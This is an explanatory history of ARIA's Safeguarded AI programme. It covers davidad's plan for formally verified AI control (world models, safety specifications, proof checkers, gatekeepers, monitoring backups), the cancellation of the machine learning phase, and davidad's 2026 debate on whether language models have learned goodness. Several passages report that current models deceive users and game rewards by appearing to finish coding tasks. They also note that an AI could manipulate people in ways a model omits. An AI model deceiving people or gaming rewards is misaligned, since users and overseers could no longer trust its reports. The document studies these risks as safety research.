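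Davidad applied this idea by separating three jobs. Some AI systems would help people describe the world and state what they wanted, others would search for a plan, and others would carry it out under time limits. He named four conditions that had to hold:

- People can build a formal model of the world that is accurate enough for the purpose, and still understand it in the way that scientists collectively understand science.
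- People can write down a set of conditions which, if the AI meets them, make a catastrophe very unlikely. The list need not cover everything people value.
- Software can prove limits on how a trained AI will behave inside the model, soon enough for the result to be useful.
- An AI with a deadline can do its task well without gaining lasting control.

If any of these turned out to be false, he expected people to find out before they used the system, so the attempt would waste effort without causing a disaster. He also regarded the plan as a stopgap. He would have preferred AI that people could trust as "virtuous moral agents", but he feared nobody would build it before very capable AI arrived.

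*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Kolly and Segerie published in April 2023, explained the plan at much greater length. They had discussed it with davidad, who proofread their text. One of them had first skimmed the original post for 15 minutes, understood little and decided that the plan could never work, but later reconsidered. They compared the world model to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and the other about spaceflight. AI systems close to human ability would translate scientific knowledge into the model, and people would check the result line by line. Davidad expected this to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. He compared his second condition to protecting listeners' hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, which someone can do without knowing anything about music.

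Kolly and Segerie also worried that the leading AI companies might have to stop building larger models for a year or more while they trained an AI in this way. They thought the work would need AI nearly as capable as the systems it aimed to make safe. Vanessa Kosoy, who had helped develop the mathematics that davidad wanted to use for uncertainty, thought only three people in the world fully understood it.

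Kolly and Segerie counted davidad among the reasons for hope, because of his wide knowledge and his experience of large projects, and added that such a plan is "heavily tied to the vision of its inventor". A month later, in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, other supporters proposed an open-source prototype, mainly of the tools for setting priorities and modelling the world. But in a review about two years after davidad's post, one of the two still knew of no public prototype, and gave this as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

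### Balancing a grid with a proof

An invented example shows how the parts work together. An AI controller decides which of three generators to run on a small electricity grid. Each generator can supply 50 megawatts, and demand varies between 80 and 100 megawatts. There is a blackout whenever supply falls below demand.

1. **The formal world model.** Engineers, with help from AI tools, write down how the grid behaves. In their model, a running generator fails in any given hour with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Failures are independent of one another, and engineers repair a failed generator by the start of the next hour. The model gives no probabilities for demand, only the range, so a proof has to hold for every value from 80 to 100. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability.
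2. **The safety specification.** The operators require the chance of a blackout on any day to be below 1 in 10,000. ARIA's 2024 thesis used the same limit in a sample specification, which counted only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing.
3. **The policy and its proof.** The AI proposes a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and supplies a proof that the policy meets the specification.
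4. **The checker.** A separate program goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step is valid.
5. **The gatekeeper.** The controller may run the grid only with a policy whose proof has passed.

Suppose the AI first tries to save fuel by running two generators. If either fails, the other supplies only 50 megawatts, which is never enough. The chance of a failure is up to 2 in 1,000 each hour and up to 4.8% over 24 hours. No valid proof can show that it is below 1 in 10,000, so the checker rejects the policy and returns a case in which the policy fails.

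The AI then proposes running all three generators. If one fails, the other two supply 100 megawatts, which covers even the highest demand. A blackout now requires two failures in the same hour. There are three possible pairs, and the probability that a given pair fails in the same hour is at most 1 in a million, so the probability of a blackout in a day is at most 24 × 3 in a million, or 0.72 in 10,000. The checker accepts the proof, and the gatekeeper lets the controller use the policy.

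A real grid has many more parts, and a very capable AI could need a long search to find a good policy with a valid proof. Checking the proof is much easier. The thesis called for a checker simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand, so they would not have to trust the AI that found the proof.

After approval, software compares the real grid with the model. If demand reaches 105 megawatts, which is outside the range the proof covered, the software can pass control to a simpler backup controller that has stronger guarantees but performs less well.

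### Three parts that ARIA could fund

The thesis set a smaller first goal than the 2022 post. By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks, where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds.

The global purpose remained a longer-term hope. Davidad used a simple game theory model in which countries or companies decide whether to restrict very powerful AI to systems with safety guarantees. They cooperate if the research would take less than about 15 years and would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. In a later version of the thesis, ARIA put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change them to 13 years and 6%. These numbers were assumptions and were not based on a survey.

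Davidad divided the work into three Technical Areas, each of which answered a particular doubt.

TA1, then named Scaffolding, was for people who thought nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. Its teams would build a language for models, specifications and proofs, and the software to store and check them. The language had to let models from different fields work together so that, for example, an epidemic model could feed into a power grid model when a lockdown changed electricity demand.

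The original TA2 was for people who accepted that much but thought an AI with proofs would never be good enough to compete. Its researchers would train AI systems to help write the models, search for proofs and produce controllers that software could verify. In simulation, at least one controller had to outperform existing ones and cope better with accidents.

TA3 was for people who expected the economy to adopt ordinary AI regardless. Its teams would find users with a safety problem, write specifications for them and eventually deploy a system.

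| Part | Work | Money offered | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 | Mathematical theory | Up to £3.5m in the first year | 10 to 16 expected, 22 projects listed |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | Software and user interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 expected |
| Original TA2 | Machine learning | £18m | Up to 5 in a first phase, then 1 |
| TA3, Phase 1 | Studying users' needs | £5.4m | 10 planned, 9 funded |
| TA3, Phase 2 | Building applications | £8.4m | 2 to 4 expected |

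The offers add up to £49.5m of the £59m, which would have left £9.5m for everything else, including later years of theory work and a fourth part of TA1. In that part, two to four teams of social scientists would study how the public could decide which risks are acceptable.

ARIA opened its first call, for theory, in 2024 and funded more projects than it had planned. The applications call followed, with a deadline of 2 October 2024. In it, ARIA sought both product developers and organisations that might use the products (ARIA, 2024). It funded nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's call for software teams ran from February to April 2025.

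In the first phase, the start-up HASH, one of the TA3 teams, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described and identified where a safeguarded AI would help most, ARIA reports. The budget for such work was small, but ARIA intended to use the teams' specifications as benchmarks for the whole programme, according to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. People who knew an industry could therefore influence what the machine learning researchers would try to achieve.

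For the original TA2, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals. It then invited anyone, including newcomers, to apply by 1 October 2025 for a single £18m grant for a non-profit body. The grant was about 31% of the programme's budget and much more than any other team could expect.

Davidad wanted one organisation because of the risk of misuse. A reliable method for making AI meet any specification would also work for someone with a harmful specification. Under the thesis, the organisation would therefore need strict security, confidentiality agreements and a diverse board to decide what to publish. TA1 teams, by contrast, had to publish their research and release their software under open licences, and TA3 teams could keep what they built as ordinary commercial property.

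These rules affected who could continue the work without davidad. Anyone can build on open mathematics and software. The TA2 organisation would have had its own staff and board, so the machine learning might have depended less on him, but nearly all of it would have depended on that one organisation. The arrangement was never properly tested, because ARIA cancelled the original TA2 in 2025 and later dropped the second phase of TA3.

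### What the Programme Director could decide

Only Davidad's name was on the thesis, and the revisions show how much he could change. After inviting public comments, he moved the applications call ahead of the machine learning call so that users' needs would shape the research earlier. In a later revision, he removed TA2's formal subdivisions, moved the social science into TA1 and accepted weaker kinds of guarantee. Theorists who won funding could also expect him to redirect their work, since the thesis described their first projects as starting points that might change every quarter or even every month. ARIA planned to judge success partly by "subjective review".

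Public comments and expert advice could persuade him, but the thesis gave nobody outside ARIA a vote on the programme's technical direction.

ARIA's leadership decides who directs the programme and how large its budget is. It could presumably also overrule a director, but ARIA's thesis and programme page don't specify when a director needs approval. They set no amount above which moving money requires the chief executive's consent, and no rule for closing an entire Technical Area. Davidad could evidently start such a change himself, as he did with the original TA2, but it is less clear whether anyone above him had to approve it.

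The programme's direction depends heavily on one person, its director. A university group can refuse to work on a problem it considers pointless, but it cannot make the director fund a different one. ARIA deliberately gives directors the freedom to choose what to fund so that they can respond quickly when circumstances change. A committee might have kept funding a plan after its author had lost confidence in it.

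### Co-authors, a Scientific Director and the Creators

Davidad had planned to make the idea less dependent on his own reputation. The roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published, much of it in his words, called for a joint position paper backed by "legendary names". The paper was supposed to come after early experiments and projects inside AI companies, but his job at ARIA let him recruit well-known supporters before anyone had built the prototypes.

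*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) appeared in May 2024, with 17 authors from 13 institutions. It defined a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that others can check. Davidad shared first authorship with Joar Skalse, the critic of SLT. Their co-authors included Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

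Davidad's programme was one of seven research agendas they named as central examples. Several were older than his thesis and came from other people, including a 2023 proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to base security on hardware with physical proofs of compliance. If davidad had abandoned the subject in 2024, others would still have worked on versions of it, though with different methods and without his programme's £59m.

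The paper also made it easier to disagree about details, because Dalrymple and colleagues ranked possible versions of each of the three components by how much safety they would provide. A world model is at level 1 if it is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, at level 3 if human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4 if someone has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0, which provides no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which provides a proof short enough for people to read.

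ARIA's revised thesis adopted this scale. The first version had asked for firm upper limits on the probability of harm, like the one in the grid example. The revision also accepted level 7, where an estimate approaches the right answer as the computer runs for longer but may be wrong when it stops. This was a concession, because Dalrymple and colleagues considered level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. It allowed Bengio's approach, in which neural networks learn to estimate probabilities over many possible theories of the world. The timing suggests that the co-authors influenced the programme's direction, although davidad still had to agree to the change.

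The paper also has a small link to the other agenda in this history, because it lists Watanabe's work among the theories that might let developers draw firmer conclusions from tests of a neural network. Skalse, one of the co-authors, has criticized SLT, so they evidently did not agree about everything they cited.

Bengio joined the programme on 7 August 2024. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes the role as scientific and strategic advice across the programme, with a focus on TA2 and TA3. His own agenda, the Cautious Scientist, aimed at strong guarantees that an AI would not take harmful actions. The role as announced gave him no say over funding, and the two areas he advised on most closely were the ones ARIA later cancelled or redirected.

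The 22 theory projects contributed more to production. Their leaders include Kosoy, whose mathematics had seemed such an obstacle in 2023, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, another co-author of the position paper. Most are academics, but they also include independent researchers, a small company and a research institute. Many had worked on probability, logic or category theory (the mathematics of how structures relate and combine) long before the programme existed, and could continue with other grants.

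The 22 research groups would find it harder to complete the programme's joint task alone. ARIA wanted their research to lead to a single dissertation-length document defining the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and proofs. Each group can produce good mathematics that doesn't fit with the others', so somebody has to choose between competing definitions. The thesis tried to encourage cooperation by judging theorists largely on how much they used one another's results, but it still left the coordination to davidad and his small team.

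By then, other people could explain the approach in public. Ammann and another co-author, Ben Goldhaber, presented it without davidad on *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A year earlier, even sympathetic readers had needed long conversations with davidad to understand it.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

A proof about the grid depends on the accuracy of the model of the grid. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson's central argument was that any guarantee would concern a simplified and uncertain model of the world. Applying it to the real world would also require detailed measurements of initial conditions. He gave the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that it would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor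 would not stop the software.

The requirement is demanding. In the grid example, a storm could disable two generators at once, which breaks the assumption that failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple formula for the effect of such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that always meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

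Suppose the grid model is wrong in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in 11 years. Over 24 hours the formula gives 0.99976, so the chance that the model fails at some point in the day may be as high as 2.4 in 10,000. If every such error could cause a blackout, that alone would be more than twice the permitted risk, even though the risk calculated in the proof was 0.72 in 10,000. To stay within the limit, the engineers would need a model that was wrong at most about once in 98 years, which they could hardly confirm by watching the grid.

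Davidad took this problem seriously because he had once raised it. In his 2022 post, he recalled criticising Russell's work because "the map is not the territory", and later deciding that people could probably make good enough maps.

Other people have since made the case in more detail. Ammann wrote the longest reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, while she was Technical Specialist on the programme. She thanked davidad for discussions but took sole responsibility for the argument. A model does not have to be exact, she wrote, as long as everything in it is true. For example, it can specify that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Formal methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows for everything that can happen and probably for some things that can't. The range of demand in the grid example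 works the same way.

She also pointed out that a model can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This model was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. The model's error had no proven limit, but Ammann suggested that monitoring could detect a mismatch and switch the robot to a backup controller.

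Dickson had made the related complaint that supporters of the approach promised failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the programme's Science and Technology Lead, replied that a specification can include a probability of harm, so the aim is a known limit on the risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues had offered two broader arguments. One was that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing instead, but a visible assumption can still be wrong. The other was that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. That doesn't follow so easily, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything that might go wrong.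 The AI's predictions might also be in a form that no human could audit.

Human behaviour is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to treat it like demand in the grid example, by listing what people might do without assigning probabilities and requiring the proof to hold for every possibility listed. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could do this for an AI that might manipulate people. If the model allows for every possible human reaction, almost no conversation will pass as safe, and if it leaves some out, a clever AI may find them. Another commenter below the same post called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and argued that nobody who had a guarantee would also need monitoring. The argument about monitoring is weaker, because engineers routinely add backups to systems they already trust, and monitoring is the most practical protection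 against the kind of error in the storm example.

A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation doubted that anyone could use the approach to run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed to the reviewer the least a useful AI should be able to do. The reviewer recommended building small prototypes to test the most doubtful steps, so that any failure would come early and waste little effort.

ARIA avoided much of the difficulty through its rules for choosing applications. It preferred fields that scientists already understand, where they can take good measurements and where small initial errors do not grow until prediction becomes impossible. Grids and supply chains roughly fit that description. Software fits it better, because the "world" may consist of little more than the inputs a program can receive and what an attacker can do. A success in any of these fields would be useful and would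 weaken the objection that formal proofs are too expensive to compete. But it would provide little evidence that the first condition in davidad's 2022 post could be met, because that condition required a model of enough of the world, including the people in it, to protect everyone from a dangerous AI.

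## The cancelled machine learning phase of November 2025

Davidad expected AI to do much of the work of building world models and finding proofs, and the original TA2 was supposed to produce that AI. In August 2024, ARIA began looking for people to run TA2 as a single non-profit organisation in the UK (ARIA, 2024). About a year later, it called off the competition without choosing anyone.

### What the winner would have built

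The winner would have taken an existing frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available, and trained copies of it for four jobs. ARIA set these out in April 2025, when it invited teams to apply for planning grants. Applied to the electricity grid example, they were:

- **World modelling:** help engineers write a formal model of the grid that people can check.
- **Coherent reasoning:** draw correct conclusions from the model when an exact calculation would take too long.
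- **Safety verification:** judge whether a plan keeps the risk of a blackout below the limit, for instance by finding a proof for a separate program to check.
- **Policy training:** produce the controller, along with a more cautious backup for times when the safety check fails.

ARIA wanted the resulting controllers to beat uncertified alternatives, such as an ordinary language model acting as an agent.

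Other teams would have relied on the winner too. It was due to approve the requirements for the programme's software by May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in August or September 2027.

### Who could apply

ARIA opened the £18m competition on 25 June 2025. New teams could enter, and so could AI companies, infrastructure companies and universities if they set up a separate British non-profit with its own board. ARIA would not give the grant directly to a for-profit company or a university, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security.

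The £18m was for 2026 and 2027. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other sources, partly to pay for running costs outside the research. ARIA left applicants to propose how to divide the money, computing power and staff among the four jobs.

Proposals could be up to 50 pages long, with about 10 for the technical plan and up to 40 for the organisation, including its legal form, board, security, long-term income and plan for finding a chief executive. The planning grants, £1m in total, paid for one or two people in each team. If all five teams used two people for the full period, the grants covered nearly three person-years of work. Teams without a grant had to prepare proposals at their own expense.

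In April, ARIA had warned applicants that it might give the £18m to nobody if it wasn't confident in any team. They had less warning that ARIA might stop wanting the work, though there was a hint in the application questions. Teams had to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, then predict how the results would change over two years through their own work and through general progress in AI, "assuming no slowdown".

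### How ARIA stopped the competition

The only detailed account is davidad's own, in the interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He recalled telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. He now expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive soon anyway, so paying a dedicated team to develop them seemed much less valuable than it had at the start.

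Davidad had still meant to complete the selection, because it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon it so close to the deadline. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Davidad quickly agreed, and they called the chief executive, who approved.

Davidad gave no dates. Applications were due by 1 October, so his remark about the deadline suggests that the first conversation took place around late September, perhaps two months before the interview came out. ARIA had planned to give applicants their results on 17 November. It is unclear whether applicants had already submitted their proposals when ARIA made the decision, or how soon ARIA told them.

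If the conversation came before the deadline, davidad cannot have based his view on a full set of finished proposals. He may have known some of the teams' ideas, since teams with planning grants could discuss their thinking with him and Bengio at least twice. But the reason he gave was about the value of the work, not the quality of the applicants.

Davidad had to hear from expert reviewers and justify his funding choices internally, but he could probably have awarded nothing without special permission. Abandoning a public competition partway through was more unusual, and he and his colleagues took that decision to the chief executive, though it is unclear from the interview whether they had to.

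Bengio, the programme's most famous scientist, does not appear in the account, although he had joined partly to advise on TA2. Unless davidad consulted him separately, Bengio had no part in the programme's largest change of direction.

### The case that TA2 was no longer worth the money

Davidad said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He saw the same pattern in measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and stressed that he was responding to the last four or five models, not to a single surprise. The graph published with the interview used METR's data on the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

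A forecast of faster AI progress would make TA2 less valuable, even if its researchers succeeded at everything they tried. Suppose the researchers could have had a good proof-writing model ready by the end of 2027. If AI companies would otherwise have released an equally good one at the end of 2029, the £18m would have bought a two-year lead. If the companies were going to release one in early 2027, the money would not have bought any lead.

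Several models in a row are better evidence than one, but davidad did not give figures for what he had expected, so readers cannot tell how large the surprise was. METR's tasks match some of TA2's four jobs better than others. Formal models and proofs are a kind of code, so a model that improves at software will probably improve at writing them. Progress in software is weaker evidence that a model could train a grid controller and put a reliable limit on its chance of failure.

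Later results support him on software. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

Companies might still have little reason to train models for the less profitable parts of the plan. Davidad answered that they are eager for difficult new tasks to train on, and that ARIA's tools could supply such tasks. A model trained to pass tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A proof has to cover all of them, so a program that checks proofs is harder to pass without a real solution. Companies could use the tools for training because they would be open source.

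This made the programme less dependent on a single grant holder, because several companies compete to build the best models. But ARIA also gave up its influence over how that machine learning would happen. The TA2 organisation would have had a board with a duty to humanity at large and milestones agreed with ARIA, while a company that downloads open-source tools accepts neither condition.

Davidad also wanted to extend the tools from cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment, to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections, now made over the internet, between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. He chose information technology partly because researchers in that field find out sooner whether something works. A DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher,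 who was about to become ARIA's chief executive, had already shown that verified software could resist attack.

### The end of TA3's second phase

In early 2026, ARIA announced that it would not open TA3's planned £8.4m second phase, because it wanted to concentrate on cybersecurity instead.

TA3 was meant to demonstrate a way of giving people access to powerful AI that was much less risky than an ordinary chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might keep the most dangerous models from the public, which ARIA now considered false. If anyone can already use such a model, a safer way to access it prevents less harm, and protecting the systems people might attack with it becomes more urgent.

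Taken together, the two decisions affected £26.4m of planned spending, or about 45% of the programme's £59m.

The nine teams already working on TA3 could finish their projects. ARIA considered extensions for a small number that had made exceptional progress and said it would contact them directly. The others could no longer compete for funding to build what they had designed. The team led by HASH, which had studied pharmaceutical supply chains, has continued its work with industrial partners to build and test its ideas, though ARIA does not specify who is paying.

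### Where the £18m went

ARIA moved the money to TA1, the programme area that covers tools. It had advertised £17.7m for TA1, counting the software and the first year of theory, so an extra £18m would roughly have doubled that budget. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all of TA1's funds, but it has not published how much each team received.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The £17.7m, the extra £18m, the £1m for planning grants, the £5.4m for TA3's first phase and the £22m that ARIA later gave to cybersecurity projects add up to £64.1m. That is £5.1m more than the whole budget, even without funding for later years of theory work. ARIA may have spent less than it advertised in some areas, or the programme may have received more money.

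It is too early to tell whether the money has achieved more in TA1 than it would have in TA2. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* in July 2026, davidad said the theory was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027, but that people could not yet try them. A proof database called Kolm was at a very early stage.

By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, including Kosoy's. It gave no reasons for the closures. The 2024 thesis had described these projects only as starting points, so some may simply have reached the end of their contracts.

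### What it cost the applicants

No applicant or Creator appears to have publicly described any harm from the changes. Their silence is only weak evidence that the harm was small, because people who build safety tools in Britain may well want to apply to ARIA again and so have reason not to criticize it.

Under the application rules, a serious team had to design an organisation, find a funder willing to promise money and preferably get letters from people who would agree to join. After the cancellation, some of this work might still be useful for another project, but much of it concerned an organisation that only ARIA had proposed to pay for. On its page of past competitions, ARIA explains the cancellation only as "part of a strategic pivot".

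The teams building the tools also lost the TA2 organisation, which would have maintained their code after the programme ended. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA listed maintenance among the questions it had yet to answer.

ARIA makes the risk clearer to applicants in its later cybersecurity competition, warning that it may pause the competition or close it early. Teams can apply at any time and work in eight-week cycles.

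### One person's forecast, or a choice that colleagues made possible

Without davidad's change of mind, the technology officer would have had no obvious reason to suggest stopping. Even if the officer had said nothing, the £18m would probably have gone unspent, because davidad already expected to choose nobody. To that extent, one person's revised forecast redirected the programme. There is less support for the idea that this happened within days, because davidad's doubts had grown over about a year, though the two conversations may have been close together.

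His colleagues still made a difference by stopping the competition. "More likely than not" could mean a probability only a little above half, so an outstanding proposal might have won if the competition had continued. Stopping it also freed the money perhaps two months sooner and spared applicants further interviews. As a founder, he might have found it harder to drop a central part of his own plan alone.

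ARIA apparently cancelled the phase without weighing the applicants' proposals, a drawback of stopping early that davidad did not mention. Applicants had to predict how their work would compare with general progress in AI, and reviewers from outside ARIA would have helped to assess the answers. The proposals were the best opportunity for anyone outside the programme to argue that the forecast was wrong, or that a dedicated team was worth paying for even if it was right.

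ARIA presented the decision about TA3 as less personal. It followed a review lasting some months, and ARIA did not attribute it to any individual. But the review was meant to fit the rest of the programme to the new direction, so it started from davidad's conclusion about TA2.

Davidad's account is also limited as evidence, because he gave it in an interview published by his employer, ARIA, which he praised for letting him act quickly. Everyone in his account agreed with him. It shows that colleagues could point out an option he had missed, but not whether any of them could have kept TA2 going once he had stopped believing in it.

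## Davidad changes his view and hands over the programme

Davidad cancelled the machine learning phase because AI was becoming capable sooner than he had expected. He had also changed his mind about how dangerous such AI would be. By early 2026 he thought that frontier language models had learned what it means to be good, and that this made alignment much easier than he had believed when he designed the programme. That spring he stepped down as Programme Director. ARIA did not mention his new views when it announced the handover, which needs a separate explanation.

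### What davidad came to believe

While still running the programme, he set out his position in two written conversations on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In *Dialogue* (davidad and Alfour, 2026), he debated Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects that aim to slow AI development. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he answered questions from a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety who writes as Vals.

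His new view was partly a return to one he had held around 2012, when he didn't worry about AI because he expected highly intelligent minds to be drawn towards good values. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, and davidad concluded that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without acquiring any wisdom. He still thought so when he designed the Open Agency Architecture, which lets people use an AI without trusting it.

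The argument he made in 2026 depends on the idea of a natural abstraction, a concept that many different minds would arrive at independently because it describes the world well. Temperature is a plausible example. Davidad believes that goodness is another, and that language models have found it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Pointing a machine towards good values takes an enormous amount of information. A system that learns only from rewards, as DeepMind's later game-playing program AlphaZero did, would almost never get there.
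2. Language models start by learning from a large share of everything people have written. That text contains the necessary information, mixed with a lot of rubbish.
3. The most efficient way for a model to become more capable is to learn human concepts and find more coherent explanations for them. Moral concepts are among them.
4. Developers now use models to write and judge the training material for later models. Davidad thinks this refines the moral concepts along with everything else.

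He describes current models as being "in the right basin", meaning that they are not yet where they should be but will get there unless something pushes them off course. He also distinguishes learning a concept from acting on it reliably, since a calculus student who understands differentiation can still make mistakes in an exam. He accepts that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users.

He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable, but he no longer wanted to reduce it by pausing AI development. He told Vals that freely available models were already close to being dangerous in hacking and biology, so a pause would leave people exposed to attacks without the better AI that could defend them. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been the wiser course. By 2026 he wanted AI to take a larger part in improving AI, because he expected this to make models morally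 better as well as more capable.

His public evidence is thin. He compared OpenAI's o3, which learned largely from rewards for answers that a program could check, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which learned more from the judgements of other AI systems. He found Opus closer to being good. But two models from different companies differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. He also cited experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Good behaviour might spread similarly, though these results are at least as much a reason to worry.

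Davidad was persuaded mainly by talking to the models. He thinks that question-and-answer tests cannot measure at all whether a model has grasped goodness, but that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Other people therefore have little evidence they can check.

Davidad's view draws on an unusual theory of ethics, in which good ways of living are those that the largest coalition of minds across all possible worlds would choose to support, even though its members can never communicate. A commenter on the conversation with Vals called the theory a "promissory note". Davidad had not shown that such a coalition has one clear definition, that its aims would suit people living now, or that AI is on course to want to join it. Someone could reject the theory and still accept that models have learned human moral concepts, but they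 would have less reason to expect those concepts to improve, rather than drift, once AI systems train one another.

### Alfour's objections and the reaction on LessWrong

Alfour doubted that there was anything for the models to find. He argued that people's moral judgement works only in situations close to ordinary life. If goodness resembled integration in calculus, he said, people would have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems, but they still argue about abortion, prisons and how to bring up children. Davidad answered that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. That is a fair reply to the idea that disagreement rules out moral truth, but it gives no reason to think a language model has discovered that truth.

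Alfour pressed harder on the conversations themselves. He argued that people absorb the associations and tastes of anything they spend a long time with, whether or not they mean to trust it, so a person who studies goodness by talking to language models may mostly be learning what language models tend to produce. Davidad conceded much of this. In late 2024 he had publicly advised people against such conversations, and he still thinks some people should refuse to have them. He had also taken a week away from the models and talked to humans before deciding whether to continue. He told Alfour that he would have stayed away if he had cared only about protecting his own judgement, but he thought it mattered more to understand the models before superintelligence arrived.

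The concession is honest, but it weakens davidad's case, because his main evidence is his own judgement of the models, which long exposure to them could distort. Alfour said he would give more weight to impressions formed by putting models in many real moral situations and classifying how they acted, or to agreement from people both men recognised as experts in morality.

Davidad and Alfour agreed that current models deceive people but disagreed about why. Davidad blamed training that rewards a model for appearing to finish a coding task, along with hostile instructions from the companies that deploy it. He thought that underneath, the models cared more about truth, and that this tendency would prevail if they had more freedom to improve themselves. He recommended pushing back on increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour considered this advice harmful, because a person who keeps objecting until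 no more lies appear may just have reached the point where they can no longer spot them. Davidad replied that he still caught subtle deceptions every day, which answers the charge that he thinks he has eliminated them but doesn't show that the tendency towards truth would prevail.

Alfour also denied that an AI's good conduct in conversation predicts how it would behave with power. Much of what people know about living well is built into laws and institutions, and he thought most individuals with great power would behave terribly. Davidad expected no single AI to gain such power, because companies run millions of copies of a model and no copy has much advantage over the others, but Alfour thought a million copies would keep lying to him.

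Davidad's one prediction that people can check, at least roughly, is that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. That is too late to help anyone decide how much to trust the models of 2026 and 2027.

One reader of *Dialogue* also objected that a model may know what goodness means and not care about it, and that a group of well-meaning AI agents can still do harm, for example when one of them has to deal with another company's fraudulent agent. Another suspected that models learn the values of whichever culture dominates their training text and report them as universal. This reader suggested testing whether a model's answers change with the language of the question, and said that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek moralised more about drug use in Russian. If the most capable models' answers still varied by language, it would be hard to maintain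 that they had found one concept of good that any mind would share.

In a wider discussion on LessWrong, some people saw only two possibilities, both remarkable: either davidad was right and the hardest part of alignment was nearly solved, or language models had misled one of the people who understood the danger best. Others thought this left out the possibility that davidad had some real evidence but was overconfident. They also thought the models' good behaviour might owe a lot to alignment researchers' work. Some doubted that anything learned from today's models would still hold after the next big change in how developers build AI.

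Davidad was still interested in formal verification. He told Alfour that nobody should use the models in critical systems without it, and he told Vals that he was taking his ARIA programme towards tools for verified software and hardware. But his reason for wanting proofs had changed. In 2022, he wanted them to contain an AI that people had no grounds to trust. By 2026, he wanted them to catch the mistakes and remaining deceptions of AI systems that he thought basically meant well, and to help those systems rebuild the world's critical software before attackers could exploit it.

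In 2023 he had argued for international governance at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three years later he also saw little hope in that, because governments had lost interest, freely available models kept improving and China was making progress in producing its own chips.

### The handover to Ammann

ARIA announced in spring 2026 that davidad had "decided to transition" to Technical Advisor and that Ammann would become Programme Director. She had applied to ARIA at his encouragement, had helped run the programme since before its launch, and by ARIA's account had effectively been leading it alongside him. ARIA usually recruits directors in groups through open applications, but this time it promoted someone who already knew the researchers and had helped make the recent decisions.

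Researchers who worked on the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. Ammann's old position went to Agustín Martínez Suñé, whose research combines formal verification with machine learning.

The timing of davidad's departure may simply reflect the length of his term, though ARIA has not given that as the reason. ARIA announced his appointment in September 2023, so an ordinary three-year term would have ended around September 2026, but the programme runs until the end of 2027. Either he would have needed an extension or someone else would have had to finish the work. He left a few months before the term would have ended, which gave Ammann about 20 months.

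His new beliefs may have contributed to the handover. Since he now thought alignment was much easier than he used to, he might have preferred to spend his time on something else. But he also believed that verified software had become more urgent, which might equally have made him want to stay.

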